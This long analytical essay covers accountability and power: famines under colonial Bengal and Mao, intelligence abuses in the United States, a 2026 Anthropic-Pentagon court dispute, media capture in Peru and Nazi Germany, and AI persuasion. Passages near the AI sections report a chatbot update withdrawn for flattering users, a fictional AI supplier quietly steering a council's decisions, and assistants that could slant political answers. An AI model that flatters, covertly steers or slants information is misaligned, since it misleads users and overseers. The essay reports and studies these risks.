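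The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, when most of the victims were probably already dead. It sent workers back to the farms, let families cook for themselves again and tolerated some private trade. In 1961 it finally shipped large amounts of grain to the countryside and began importing more grain than it exported. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million, and the demographer Judith Banister put it at 30 million. The party blamed the weather and corrupt local officials, and encouraged peasants to punish those officials. Mao remained party chairman until he died in 1976.

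The quotas had much the same effect as the land tax in Bengal. Both governments fixed what they would take before they knew the size of the harvest, so when a harvest fell short, the growers absorbed nearly the whole loss. Khan's proposal to tax what people had grown would have split the loss between the growers and the government. The growers in neither country could make the government consider such a change.

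### Sen's claim about famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument linking these disasters to accountability. He wrote that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He argued that a government facing elections and opposition parties has an incentive to act because it will suffer politically if it lets people starve, and that newspapers give it the information it needs by reporting hunger early. Sen mainly compared China with India, which was also very poor but had no famine on anything like that scale after independence in 1947. Under British rule, two to three million people had died in the Bengal famine of 1943.

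Most objections concern smaller disasters. During a drought in the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government put millions of people to work on relief projects. Sen's supporters treat this as a success, but Dyson and Arup Maharatna estimated that about 130,000 more people died than normal. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 both had elected governments and critical newspapers when people starved. The political scientist Olivier Rubin used cases from these three countries to argue that democracy gives much less protection than Sen claimed. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer's explanation is that if hunger threatens only a small part of the electorate, an elected government may lose fewer votes by ignoring it than by taxing everyone else to pay for relief.

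Sen's defenders reply that he limited his claim to "substantial" famines, and that a famine that kills thousands is very different from one that kills millions. They add that Malawi and Niger were young democracies with weak institutions. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the claim harder to refute. If every counterexample can be dismissed because the famine was too small or the country wasn't democratic enough, the claim is true almost by definition. It holds up better as a matter of degree. Free elections and a free press appear to make mass starvation much less likely, but they don't rule out smaller famines.

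Another objection is that famines have also stopped without democracy. Roy points out that they became rare in India from about 1915, three decades before independence. He says a good theory should explain both why famines happened and why they stopped, and that colonialism fails this test because famines stopped while colonial rule continued. Railways had made it cheaper to move grain, and officials had better statistics and relief procedures. China has also had no famine since 1961, although the same party has stayed in power. Meng and colleagues note that the government later took a much smaller share of the harvest, and that production per head never again fell by as much. Roy's test is too strict, because a disaster can need two causes and end when either is removed. Still, better information and transport can prevent famine under rulers who answer to nobody. This protection is fragile,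 as the Bengal famine of 1943 shows. It came after three decades of progress, when a wartime government had other priorities.

Sen never claimed that democracy ends ordinary hunger. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's normal death rate was so far above China's that the difference killed more people every eight years than China's famine had. Starving crowds make news and embarrass ministers, but the death of a child after years of poor food and bad water usually doesn't. So accountability gives most protection against harm that is sudden, visible and easy to blame on somebody.

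### Why unaccountable rulers are badly informed

Rulers who can punish anyone have trouble finding out what people think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the *dictator's dilemma*. The more people fear a ruler, the more they praise him whatever their real opinion, so he cannot tell who is loyal and who is only frightened. Fear also leads officials to hide failures. In 1962, Mao admitted to seven thousand officials that without democracy the leadership could not know what was happening below.

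Choosing loyal subordinates makes the problem worse. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model how a rational ruler ends up in an "informational bubble". Repression reduces the immediate threat to him but means he would suffer more if he lost power, so he starts to value loyalty over competence in his advisers. Less competent advisers make a serious mistake more likely, and better-informed subordinates cannot stop it. The model shows only that this could happen without anyone being foolish, not how often it does.

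The Soviet census of 1937 counted 162 million people, far fewer than Stalin had planned for, partly because of a famine earlier in the decade. The government suppressed the result and, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, executed the officials responsible. Two years later, their successors reported a population of 170 million.

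Luis Martínez, an economist at the University of Chicago, measured this kind of falsification across many countries in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). He compared the growth that governments reported with the growth in electric light at night, as recorded by satellites. Richer places use more light, and governments can't easily fake it. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, even after he allowed for other differences between the countries. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a true rate of 4 per cent would be reported as about 5.4 per cent. The gap was wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints.

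Martínez also looked at which parts of the figures were inflated. He told the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* that autocracies report honestly on items that outsiders can check, such as foreign trade, where the other country keeps its own records. They exaggerate public investment and government spending, which nobody outside can verify. This pattern makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to an innocent difference in how autocracies use electricity. Democracies also overstate growth a little. Chan and his co-authors found that when democratic governments overstated it by about 1 per cent, the share of people intending to vote for them later rose by about half a per cent.

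These results concern what governments publish, and a ruler may lie to the public while keeping accurate figures for himself. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, reportedly told an American diplomat in 2007 that he distrusted his province's growth figures and looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. So a careful official can get around false reports if he knows they are false and can compare them with something his subordinates have not had a chance to alter.

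### Could AI deepen or correct these errors?

AI could make a ruler's information worse. In *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Farrell, Newman and Wallace reject the common view that AI simply strengthens dictators. A system that learns from frightened officials and censored conversations will reproduce what people were willing to say, though it may appear to show a ruler what the public wants without the risk of elections or open debate. If the ruler acts on this and punishes those who disagree, the next round of data will be even more distorted. According to a passage quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization, Optimized*, AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing "their own ideologies and fantasies". Farrell and colleagues accept that AI systems are biased in democracies too, but people harmed by the bias there can protest and seek redress.

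An AI model trained on China's inflated county harvest reports from 1958 would have predicted huge crops for 1959, and planners might have trusted it more than an official they knew to be ambitious. It could have turned those predictions into quotas faster than clerks. Modern chatbots also tend to agree with their users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering, a fault that a ruler surrounded by loyalists would not have complained about.

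But a ruler could also use AI to find out what subordinates hide. Software can estimate crops from satellite images, which county officials can't edit. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* makes a similar case for night-time lights, which it treats as a neutral check on official statistics that might push countries to report more honestly. With crop estimates like these, a Chinese planner in 1959 could have checked each county's claimed harvest and lowered the quota before the state collected the grain.

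The quality of the data will probably decide which effect is stronger. A ruler may get accurate information about harvests, because images and shipping records are hard to falsify, but learn little about what his people think, because opinions and complaints are easy to suppress. The people who build the system, choose its data and tell the ruler when it gets things wrong also have the same reasons to be afraid as a county official. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* includes a fictional scenario in which the company that supplies a governing council's AI also controls what its members learn, and gradually steers their decisions.

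Better information helps only if the ruler wants to use it for people's benefit. The council in Calcutta knew about the dead in Purnea, and Mao had his report in April 1959. Ignorance can also restrain a ruler. If he can't tell which districts resent him, he may have to keep all of them reasonably content, whereas a ruler who knows could send grain to some and police to others. AI that solved the dictator's dilemma might therefore prevent a famine caused by false reports but also make the government more oppressive.

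### Repression, growth and the range of outcomes

Bengal and China are extreme cases, and some autocracies have prospered, so averages across many countries are also needed. In a 2004 study of 147 countries from 1976 to 1996, Christian Davenport and David Armstrong compared levels of democracy with political killings, torture, disappearances and imprisonment. Repression was lower only in countries that were close to fully democratic; across the rest of the scale, somewhat more democratic governments were no less repressive. Partial checks may therefore protect people very little, and a democracy that loses some of its checks could fall below the level at which they work. The study can miss repression that works through fear, because a government that people already fear may seldom need to arrest anyone.

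Average growth rates also favour democracy, but modestly. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson, studied 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. Countries often become democratic during an economic crisis, which can make democracy look better or worse for growth than it is, so the study compared new democracies with countries whose incomes had recently followed a similar path. It found that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20 per cent over 25 years. That is roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is valuable but far too little to notice in any one country. If Martínez is right that autocracies inflate their growth figures, the true advantage is larger.

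Some autocracies did far better than that average. General Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in a 1961 coup and ruled until 1979. During his rule, income per person rose from under $100 to about $1,800, without adjusting for inflation. Singapore held regular elections under Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister from 1959 to 1990, but his party won every seat in four general elections in a row, and his government detained opponents without trial. Income per person there rose from about $430 in 1960 to nearly $12,000 in 1990. Both countries also invested heavily in schools.

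Part of the explanation may be that both governments got reliable information from abroad. Park set export targets and reviewed progress at monthly meetings with officials and business leaders. Managers could not invent export success the way commune officials could invent a harvest, because a foreign buyer either paid for a shipment or did not. Singapore depended on foreign companies that could leave. Both countries also had reason to fear for their survival, South Korea because of the North and Singapore because it was tiny and had just separated from Malaysia. These pressures made mistakes dangerous for the government without giving anyone a right to question it. South Korea also kept growing quickly after it became a democracy in 1987, so dictatorship was not essential to its success.

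Autocracies may have had both the best and the worst results because so much depends on who happens to rule. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested this in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. They found that growth did change, mostly in autocracies and especially where the ruler faced few constraints, but they found no clear effect in democracies. William Easterly and Steven Pennings later showed that growth varies so much by chance that a country's record under a leader is weak evidence of that leader's contribution, so growth records can't reliably identify the good autocrats. The general pattern still fits other work. Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira reported in 2002 that growth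 varies more among autocracies than among democracies, and more from year to year within an autocracy than within a democracy.

This greater variance matters for judging risk even if the average is the same. Suppose a group of democracies all grow by 2 per cent a year, while in a group of autocracies half grow by 8 per cent under able rulers and half shrink by 4 per cent under incompetent ones. Both groups average 2 per cent. After ten years the democracies are 22 per cent richer, the well-run autocracies have more than doubled their income, and the badly run ones have lost a third of theirs. The autocracies have gained more on average, 41 per cent against 22. But people who live close to hunger may not survive losing a third of their income, and growth in another country does not help them.

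The comparison also assumes that nobody can replace a bad ruler for ten years. Voters in a democracy can usually do so sooner, which is one reason democracy's worst results are less extreme. Autocrats eventually die or lose power, and China changed course within a few years of Mao's death. 80,000 Hours argues that people who concentrated power with the help of AI would probably also use AI to secure their rule, so the harm could last much longer.

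## How have secret agencies in democracies used their power?

Democracies also have agencies that few outsiders can question, because their work is secret. The fullest public record of such agencies' actions comes from the United States. In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The committee obtained internal files and questioned officials under oath. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) concluded that the agencies had investigated many Americans whom nobody suspected of a crime, and had regularly collected details of people's personal and political lives in which the government had no legitimate interest. The agencies did this under elected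 presidents, in a country with independent courts and a free press.

### COINTELPRO and Martin Luther King

In 1956 the FBI began COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", a covert campaign against the American Communist Party. According to the Church Committee, the Bureau acted partly out of frustration with Supreme Court rulings that limited what the government could do openly against dissident groups. It added the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups in 1964, black organisations in 1967 and the student left in 1968. Unlike the Communists, most of the students had no ties to a hostile power. Agents tried to break up marriages, get people sacked and provoke gang warfare between violent groups. By the time the programme ended in 1971, headquarters had approved more than two thousand such actions.

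The Church Committee's staff report *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists three purposes behind the FBI's covert programs against domestic groups: protecting national security, preventing violence, and maintaining the existing social and political order. Some targets were violent, including the Klan, which had committed murders. But no law gave the FBI the job of defending the social order, and that purpose allowed it to treat almost any effective protester as a target.

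Martin Luther King was the FBI's most prominent target. A House committee's report in the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records* says the FBI opened its security investigation of his organisation in 1962 because it suspected that two of his advisers were Communists. Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King's telephones in October 1963. From January 1964, the Bureau also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms without asking Kennedy's permission. That November it posted King a tape made from the recordings, with an anonymous letter that he understood as an invitation to kill himself. The Church Committee found that the FBI had tried to "destroy" King, and that this broke the law and offended "fundamental human decency".

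In August 1963 William Sullivan's Domestic Intelligence Division reported that the Communist Party had largely failed to influence black Americans, a finding that could have stopped the FBI's campaign against King. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, rejected the report sarcastically. Within a week Sullivan wrote that his division had been wrong and that King was the most dangerous black leader in the country. He later testified that he hadn't believed this but had expected to lose his career if he held out. Although he worked in a democracy, his position was much like that of a Chinese county official in 1959.

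### Opened letters and copied telegrams

In the early 1950s CIA officers in New York began recording the addresses on letters to and from the Soviet Union. They soon began opening some of the letters without a warrant, which was a crime. In 1954 CIA officials asked the postmaster general for permission to photograph envelopes, but there is no sign that they told him officers were opening letters. By 1973 about 28 million letters had passed through the project, and officers had opened about 215,000 of them. They chose some using a watch list, which grew to include peace groups and writers, and others more or less at random, including letters belonging to Richard Nixon and Senator Frank Church.

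Nixon could not stop the CIA's mail-opening project because he didn't know about it. In June 1970 the heads of the intelligence agencies sent him a list of surveillance methods to approve and told him that covert mail opening had ended. He approved the methods in July, then withdrew his approval five days later after Hoover objected. The CIA went on opening letters for another two and a half years. William Cotter, the chief postal inspector, had once worked for the CIA and knew about the project. In early 1973 he said he would stop cooperating unless someone senior authorised it, and the project ended because nobody was willing to.

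After the Second World War the US army asked three telegraph companies to keep supplying copies of international telegrams, as they had done during the war. The copies went to the NSA and its predecessors. The companies' lawyers doubted that supplying them was legal, so successive defence secretaries privately reassured executives in 1947 and 1949. The companies do not appear to have asked for assurances again, and they supplied telegrams until 1975. The original aim was to read foreign governments' coded messages. But in the early 1960s two of the companies started storing telegrams on magnetic tape, which let the NSA search them by computer for the names of individual Americans. Other agencies supplied the names, at first mainly of people who dealt with Cuba and later of opponents of the Vietnam War.

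### Why the mandates widened

Each programme started with a limited permission, or at least a limited purpose. Staff then added names and groups one at a time, and each addition was easy to make and resembled the one before it. In an open programme, somebody would have had to defend the step from Communists to students before a judge or a parliamentary committee that could refuse. Secrecy removed what Bovens calls a forum, so no one ever had to decide that the FBI should disrupt student politics in general. Reviews inside the agencies did not replace it. When CIA officials reviewed the mail project, they worried a good deal about what to say if it leaked. Agencies that received the results also had reason to ask for more.

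Some uses of this power were choices by elected leaders rather than the result of gradual drift. Presidents Johnson and Nixon both pressed the CIA to find foreign backing for the antiwar movement. When it reported finding very little, they told it to look harder. Secrecy protected them from having to defend this choice to voters.

### What the reforms achieved, and what they missed

Outsiders exposed COINTELPRO. In March 1971 burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and posted copies to newspapers, and Hoover closed the programme the next month. After the Church inquiry, the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. The attorney general also issued rules on when the FBI could investigate political groups. The FBI's domestic security cases fell from more than 20,000 in 1973 to a few hundred by the autumn of 1976. The Foreign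 Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to persuade a special court that a target was a foreign power or its agent before it could tap the target's communications in the United States. The court sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side.

The agencies have a good case for some of this secrecy. A suspect who learns of a wiretap stops using the telephone, a foreign service that fears leaks stops sharing intelligence, and an exposed informer may be killed. These risks justify hiding targets and methods, but they are weaker reasons for hiding what the government thinks the law allows.

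After September 2001 the NSA began secretly collecting records of nearly all telephone calls that certain American companies handled. The records included numbers, times and durations but not the conversations. *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (barnoldlaw, 2014) reports that the surveillance court authorised this under Section 215 of the Patriot Act from 2006, renewing its order about every ninety days. The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists. Three months earlier, Senator Ron Wyden had asked the director of national intelligence at an open hearing whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. The director answered, "No, sir." Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew this was false, but secrecy rules stopped him from saying so.

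Congress and the president asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, to examine the programme. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) shows that an analyst could start from one suspicious number and follow its contacts for three steps. If every number had 75 new contacts, the second step would reach 5,625 numbers and the third more than 420,000.

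The board concluded that the programme had no viable legal foundation. Section 215 let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation, but the NSA was collecting everybody's records in case some became relevant later. The court did not write a full opinion explaining why this was lawful until after Snowden's disclosures. Officials had at first said that surveillance helped stop dozens of plots, but the board found no case in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. Two of its five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, voted against ending the programme, IAPP reported. They thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable, and that the records could be useful even without stopping a plot, for instance by showing quickly that a foreign attack had no American connection. A year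 later the board's recommendation to end the programme was still "not implemented", according to Common Dreams (2015). Congress passed a law that June ending the bulk collection.

Secret oversight did catch some abuses. In January 2009 government lawyers told the court that the NSA had been checking new records every day against nearly 18,000 telephone numbers, although fewer than 2,000 of them met the required standard of suspicion. For several months afterwards, the court made the NSA seek approval for each search. The court's presiding judge also reported that it had required substantive changes to about a quarter of the applications it received in the summer of 2013, which is evidence against the common charge that it approved everything. And the same board that condemned the telephone programme found another, which targets foreigners abroad, to be valuable and lawful at its core. Judges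 and lawyers working in secret seem able to enforce an existing rule, but they did much worse at deciding whether the rule itself was lawful, because nobody had the job of arguing that it wasn't.

### When software does the reading

The CIA opened fewer than 1 per cent of the letters available to it in New York. Its officers steamed envelopes open with a kettle and a narrow stick, and someone then had to read the letters. Even the East German Stasi, with about 90,000 full-time staff, could not listen to everyone. Agencies had to choose whom to watch, so a judge could be asked to approve or refuse each target.

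Computers removed much of this limit for names on telegrams, and later for records of who called whom. Language models could remove it for the content of messages. If the 28 million letters averaged 300 words and a model could read a million words for a dollar, reading them all would cost about $8,400. An agency could then read everything and choose its targets from what it found. It could also search old messages whenever a new group attracted suspicion, so widening its mandate again would require only a new instruction.

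If software does the sorting, fewer people are also needed, and so fewer can object or tell anyone. The mail project ended because a postal inspector refused to go on, and the public learned about the telephone records from a contractor.

Some limits would remain, because models make mistakes. A system that monitored 250 million adults, caught all 1,000 real plotters among them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would produce about 251,000 names, and only about one in 250 would belong to a plotter. Investigators would still have to check the names by hand, so the shortage of staff would protect people from a full investigation, though not from having their messages read. It would protect them less from a government that wanted to intimidate its critics, because a government can freeze an account or cancel a permit without investigating anybody. Software can also help overseers.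 The surveillance court could have had every number on the NSA's list checked automatically in 2006, instead of learning about the problem in 2009.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic's attempt to limit what the American military could do with its AI ended up in court. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, the company's family of AI models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked in autumn 2025 for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

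Both sides' documents are in the court record. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He offered to help the Department of War move to another supplier. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said publicly that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and that unelected executives should not have it. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, argued in a memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He later added that Anthropic had expected officials to call for permission each time they needed an exception.

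On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. The company challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused a statute meant to counter sabotage by an adversary. She wrote that the department could choose another supplier but could not impose these penalties. She noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

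On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and that the majority did not think the person had to mean harm. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that Anthropic could enforce its terms by training Claude to refuse, and that a defence system might then "fail to engage". The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

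The courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found that the department's usage limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not monitor the department's use of a delivered model, change the model or switch it off. Katsas pointed to refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had already blocked some government users' requests. Both accounts can be true, since a company that cannot change a delivered model can still train refusals into the next one. But Lin noted that the department tests each new model before using it, which should reveal many such refusals.

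On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes, that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

Seventeen former security officials supported the request for a rehearing, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*). The court had not decided by then, though Morse thought it would probably agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence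 work.

Hegseth was right that nobody elected Anthropic, and a company can drop its terms as easily as it adopts them. A company's refusal is an implicit check that works only while the government needs that particular supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. The telegraph companies also had doubts, but private assurances overcame them. Anthropic could not have enforced its own ban on mass surveillance, because it could not see what the department asked Claude to do. The people under surveillance would have had no rights under the contract and no way of knowing about it. The dispute did bring internal emails and memos before a judge, which the telegraph companies never did.

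The department's alternative is a promise to stay within the law, but what that promise rules out depends on who interprets the law. In 2012 the telephone-records programme counted as lawful because the only court that had considered it had approved it in secret. A supplier that had agreed to "all lawful uses" would have had no grounds to refuse to help.

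## What happens when a few people control what citizens can learn?

A government that controls the news can hide what its ministers, judges and members of parliament do, which leaves voters with little to judge them on. Political scientists call this *media capture*, the control of news outlets by the people those outlets should scrutinise. Governments rarely leave good evidence of how they achieved it, but Peru's did in the 1990s, because the man who ran the effort kept receipts for the payments he made.

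### What Montesinos paid for Peru's television

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990. His adviser and intelligence chief was Vladimiro Montesinos, a disgraced army officer who had since worked as a lawyer for drug dealers. In 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution. Elections returned in 1995, and Peru formally had an opposition, a judiciary and a free press again, but Montesinos bribed people in all three. He demanded receipts and sometimes signed contracts, and he filmed people taking his cash so that they couldn't expose him without exposing themselves.

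In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used Montesinos's records to compare the bribes he paid. They found that he paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times as much as a judge or a politician. The figures cover 1998 to 2000, when he was trying to secure a third term for Fujimori. The total for judges is partly a guess because the records are incomplete.

| Whom he bribed | Usual monthly payment | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
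|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 in the senior courts | $250,000 | Three of the five on the Supreme Court |
| Members of Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten more for a majority |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million at the largest | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

In return for the money, Channel 2 agreed to a contract that let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired. The contract also barred the channel from broadcasting anything about candidates for president or Congress without his written approval.

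McMillan and Zoido explain the prices partly by the last column. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch sides and another five to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. If one member asked too much, Montesinos could approach another. But he needed all the big television channels, because any one could broadcast what the others suppressed. Each owner could therefore charge more.

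Their other explanation is that television informs millions of people at once, and each of them knows that the others have seen the broadcast. This matters because people who are angry with a government usually won't risk protesting unless they expect many others to join them. Newspapers reached far fewer people. On one tape, Montesinos dismissed *El Comercio*, a respected daily, because it printed only 80,000 copies.

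Television owners were also richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month would not have impressed them. McMillan and Zoido reply that the channels were heavily in debt, which should have made their owners cheaper to bribe. That is a fair answer, but the two economists also describe another reason the judges were cheap. By 1997 Fujimori had moved 73 per cent of the judiciary to provisional posts, from which the government could dismiss them, so Montesinos was buying courts that the government had already weakened. His payments reflect both what he feared and what he could buy cheaply, which makes them an imperfect measure of how strong each check would have been in a healthier democracy.

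The checks also depended on one another, so the government could use judges, who were cheaper to bribe, to take a television channel from its owner. Baruch Ivcher, who owned most of Channel 2, said he had turned down a bribe of $19 million. In 1997 his channel reported on torture inside the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship, so he could no longer legally own a channel, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders.

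Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of subscribers. In September 2000 two opposition congressmen obtained a tape of him paying a colleague, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Channel N broadcast it repeatedly, activists showed it on large screens in the streets, and the bribed channels then broadcast it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. But the economy was already doing badly, and a rigged election that May had brought crowds onto the streets. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass his opponents. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in office and the protests faded.

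### Why each extra outlet raises the price

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models what a government must pay to keep news outlets silent. In the model, several outlets hold the same proof that the ruler is bad. Audiences want the story and split equally among the outlets that report it. The ruler can offer each outlet money, or a favour worth money, to suppress the story.

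Suppose a country has two outlets, and a story the ruler wants to suppress would earn $12 million for an outlet that reported it alone, or $6 million for each if both reported it. Offering each outlet $6 million would not be enough, because if one accepted, the other could refuse and earn the full $12 million. The ruler must therefore offer each outlet $12 million, or $24 million altogether.

With ten outlets, each would earn only $1.2 million if they all reported the story. But the ruler still has to pay each one $12 million, or $120 million in total, because an outlet that refused while the other nine kept quiet would again have the whole audience. If staying in office is worth $60 million to him, he can afford to silence five outlets at most, so he will buy silence in the first country and give up in the second.

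Bribes also lose value when they are indirect, and a government may have to disguise them as tax breaks or favourable regulations. If the ruler must spend $2 to give an owner $1 of benefit, the price per outlet doubles to $24 million, and he can afford two outlets but not three. In general, the ruler captures the media when *n* × *τ* × *a* is no greater than *r*. Here *n* is the number of independent outlets, *τ* is the cost of delivering one dollar of benefit, *a* is what a single outlet would earn from the story, and *r* is the value of staying in office. Besley and Prat expect *τ* to be lower for an owner with other businesses, because the government has more ways to do him a favour. Ten newspapers with one owner would count as a single outlet, because they would not compete with each other for the story.

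Besley and Prat's evidence from 88 countries fits the model but doesn't prove it. Where the state owned a large part of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. But long-serving rulers may be more likely to take over newspapers, and Besley and Prat don't claim the link is causal.

The model assumes that every outlet has the proof. In one extension, outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, and the ruler then has to pay only those that found the story. If only two of ten outlets employ investigative reporters, he might have to pay no more than two. If more outlets split the same audience, each could also become too poor to investigate anything. So the number of outlets is a good guide to what the ruler must pay to keep a story quiet only if most of them can do serious reporting. The model also leaves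 out force, which Fujimori's government used against Ivcher when money failed.

### German radio before and after January 1933

Germany provides a measurement of how many votes a ruler gains by controlling broadcasting, which neither the Peruvian prices nor the model shows. Control of German radio changed hands suddenly between elections. Until 1929 the radio mostly avoided politics. The Weimar government then began broadcasting political news and speeches that favoured it, and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis controlled the radio, and he spoke on it sixteen times in the five weeks before the March election.

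In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) calculated radio signal strength in each of 958 districts and compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with better and worse reception. They allowed for differences in population, wealth and earlier voting. They estimate that in September 1930, when the party's opponents ran radio, it lowered the Nazi vote to about 18.2 per cent, from the 22.3 per cent the party would have won without it. They estimate that in March 1933, weeks after the Nazis took control of radio, it raised their vote to 43.9 per cent from 41.0.

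These effects are modest. The Nazis' vote share rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to about 18 per cent in 1930 despite hostile radio. Assuming four voters per radio subscription, Adena and colleagues estimate that the government's broadcasts changed the votes of about 37 per cent of listeners in 1930, and that the Nazis' broadcasts changed the votes of about 10 per cent in 1933. The Nazi figure may be lower because their campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio, and because it is easier to put voters off a party than to win them over to it.

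Later propaganda worked best on people who already leaned towards its message. In towns with a long history of anti-Semitism, which the researchers traced as far back as fourteenth-century pogroms, better radio reception led to more anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and more deportations of Jews, many of which followed denunciations by neighbours. In towns where anti-Semitism had historically been low, better reception had the opposite effect.

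Hitler inherited state control of radio from his predecessors, as he did the emergency decrees. In the second half of 1932 they put the regional broadcasting companies under the interior ministry, and ministers used a daily slot to promote their policies.

### Could the suppliers of AI assistants tilt what citizens hear?

Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. A handful of companies supply most of these chatbots. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out that these companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The companies could do this even if every party and citizen had equal access to the models.

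Slant in an AI assistant would be harder to notice than slant in a television channel. Anyone can record a news programme and complain about it, but an assistant answers each person separately and in different words, so a user who receives a slanted answer does not know what others were told. Users would therefore lack the shared knowledge that made television so dangerous to Montesinos.

AI assistants could let a government pay less to suppress a story. In Besley and Prat's model, a news outlet demands a large payment to keep quiet because it would win a large audience by breaking the story. But a person who asks an assistant about a minister can't tell what the answer left out and so has no reason to switch to a competitor, which means the company loses little by keeping quiet. A company with large government contracts also has something to lose by offending the government, as Anthropic's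 dispute with the Department of War showed. Most assistants now search the web, however, and would have trouble denying a story that newspapers had already published. Capturing the assistants alone would work best on matters that the press had not covered or that most people had not heard about.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive the models can be when told to persuade. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with nearly 19,000 text conversations and about 6,900 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI, and compared their change in agreement with that of people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

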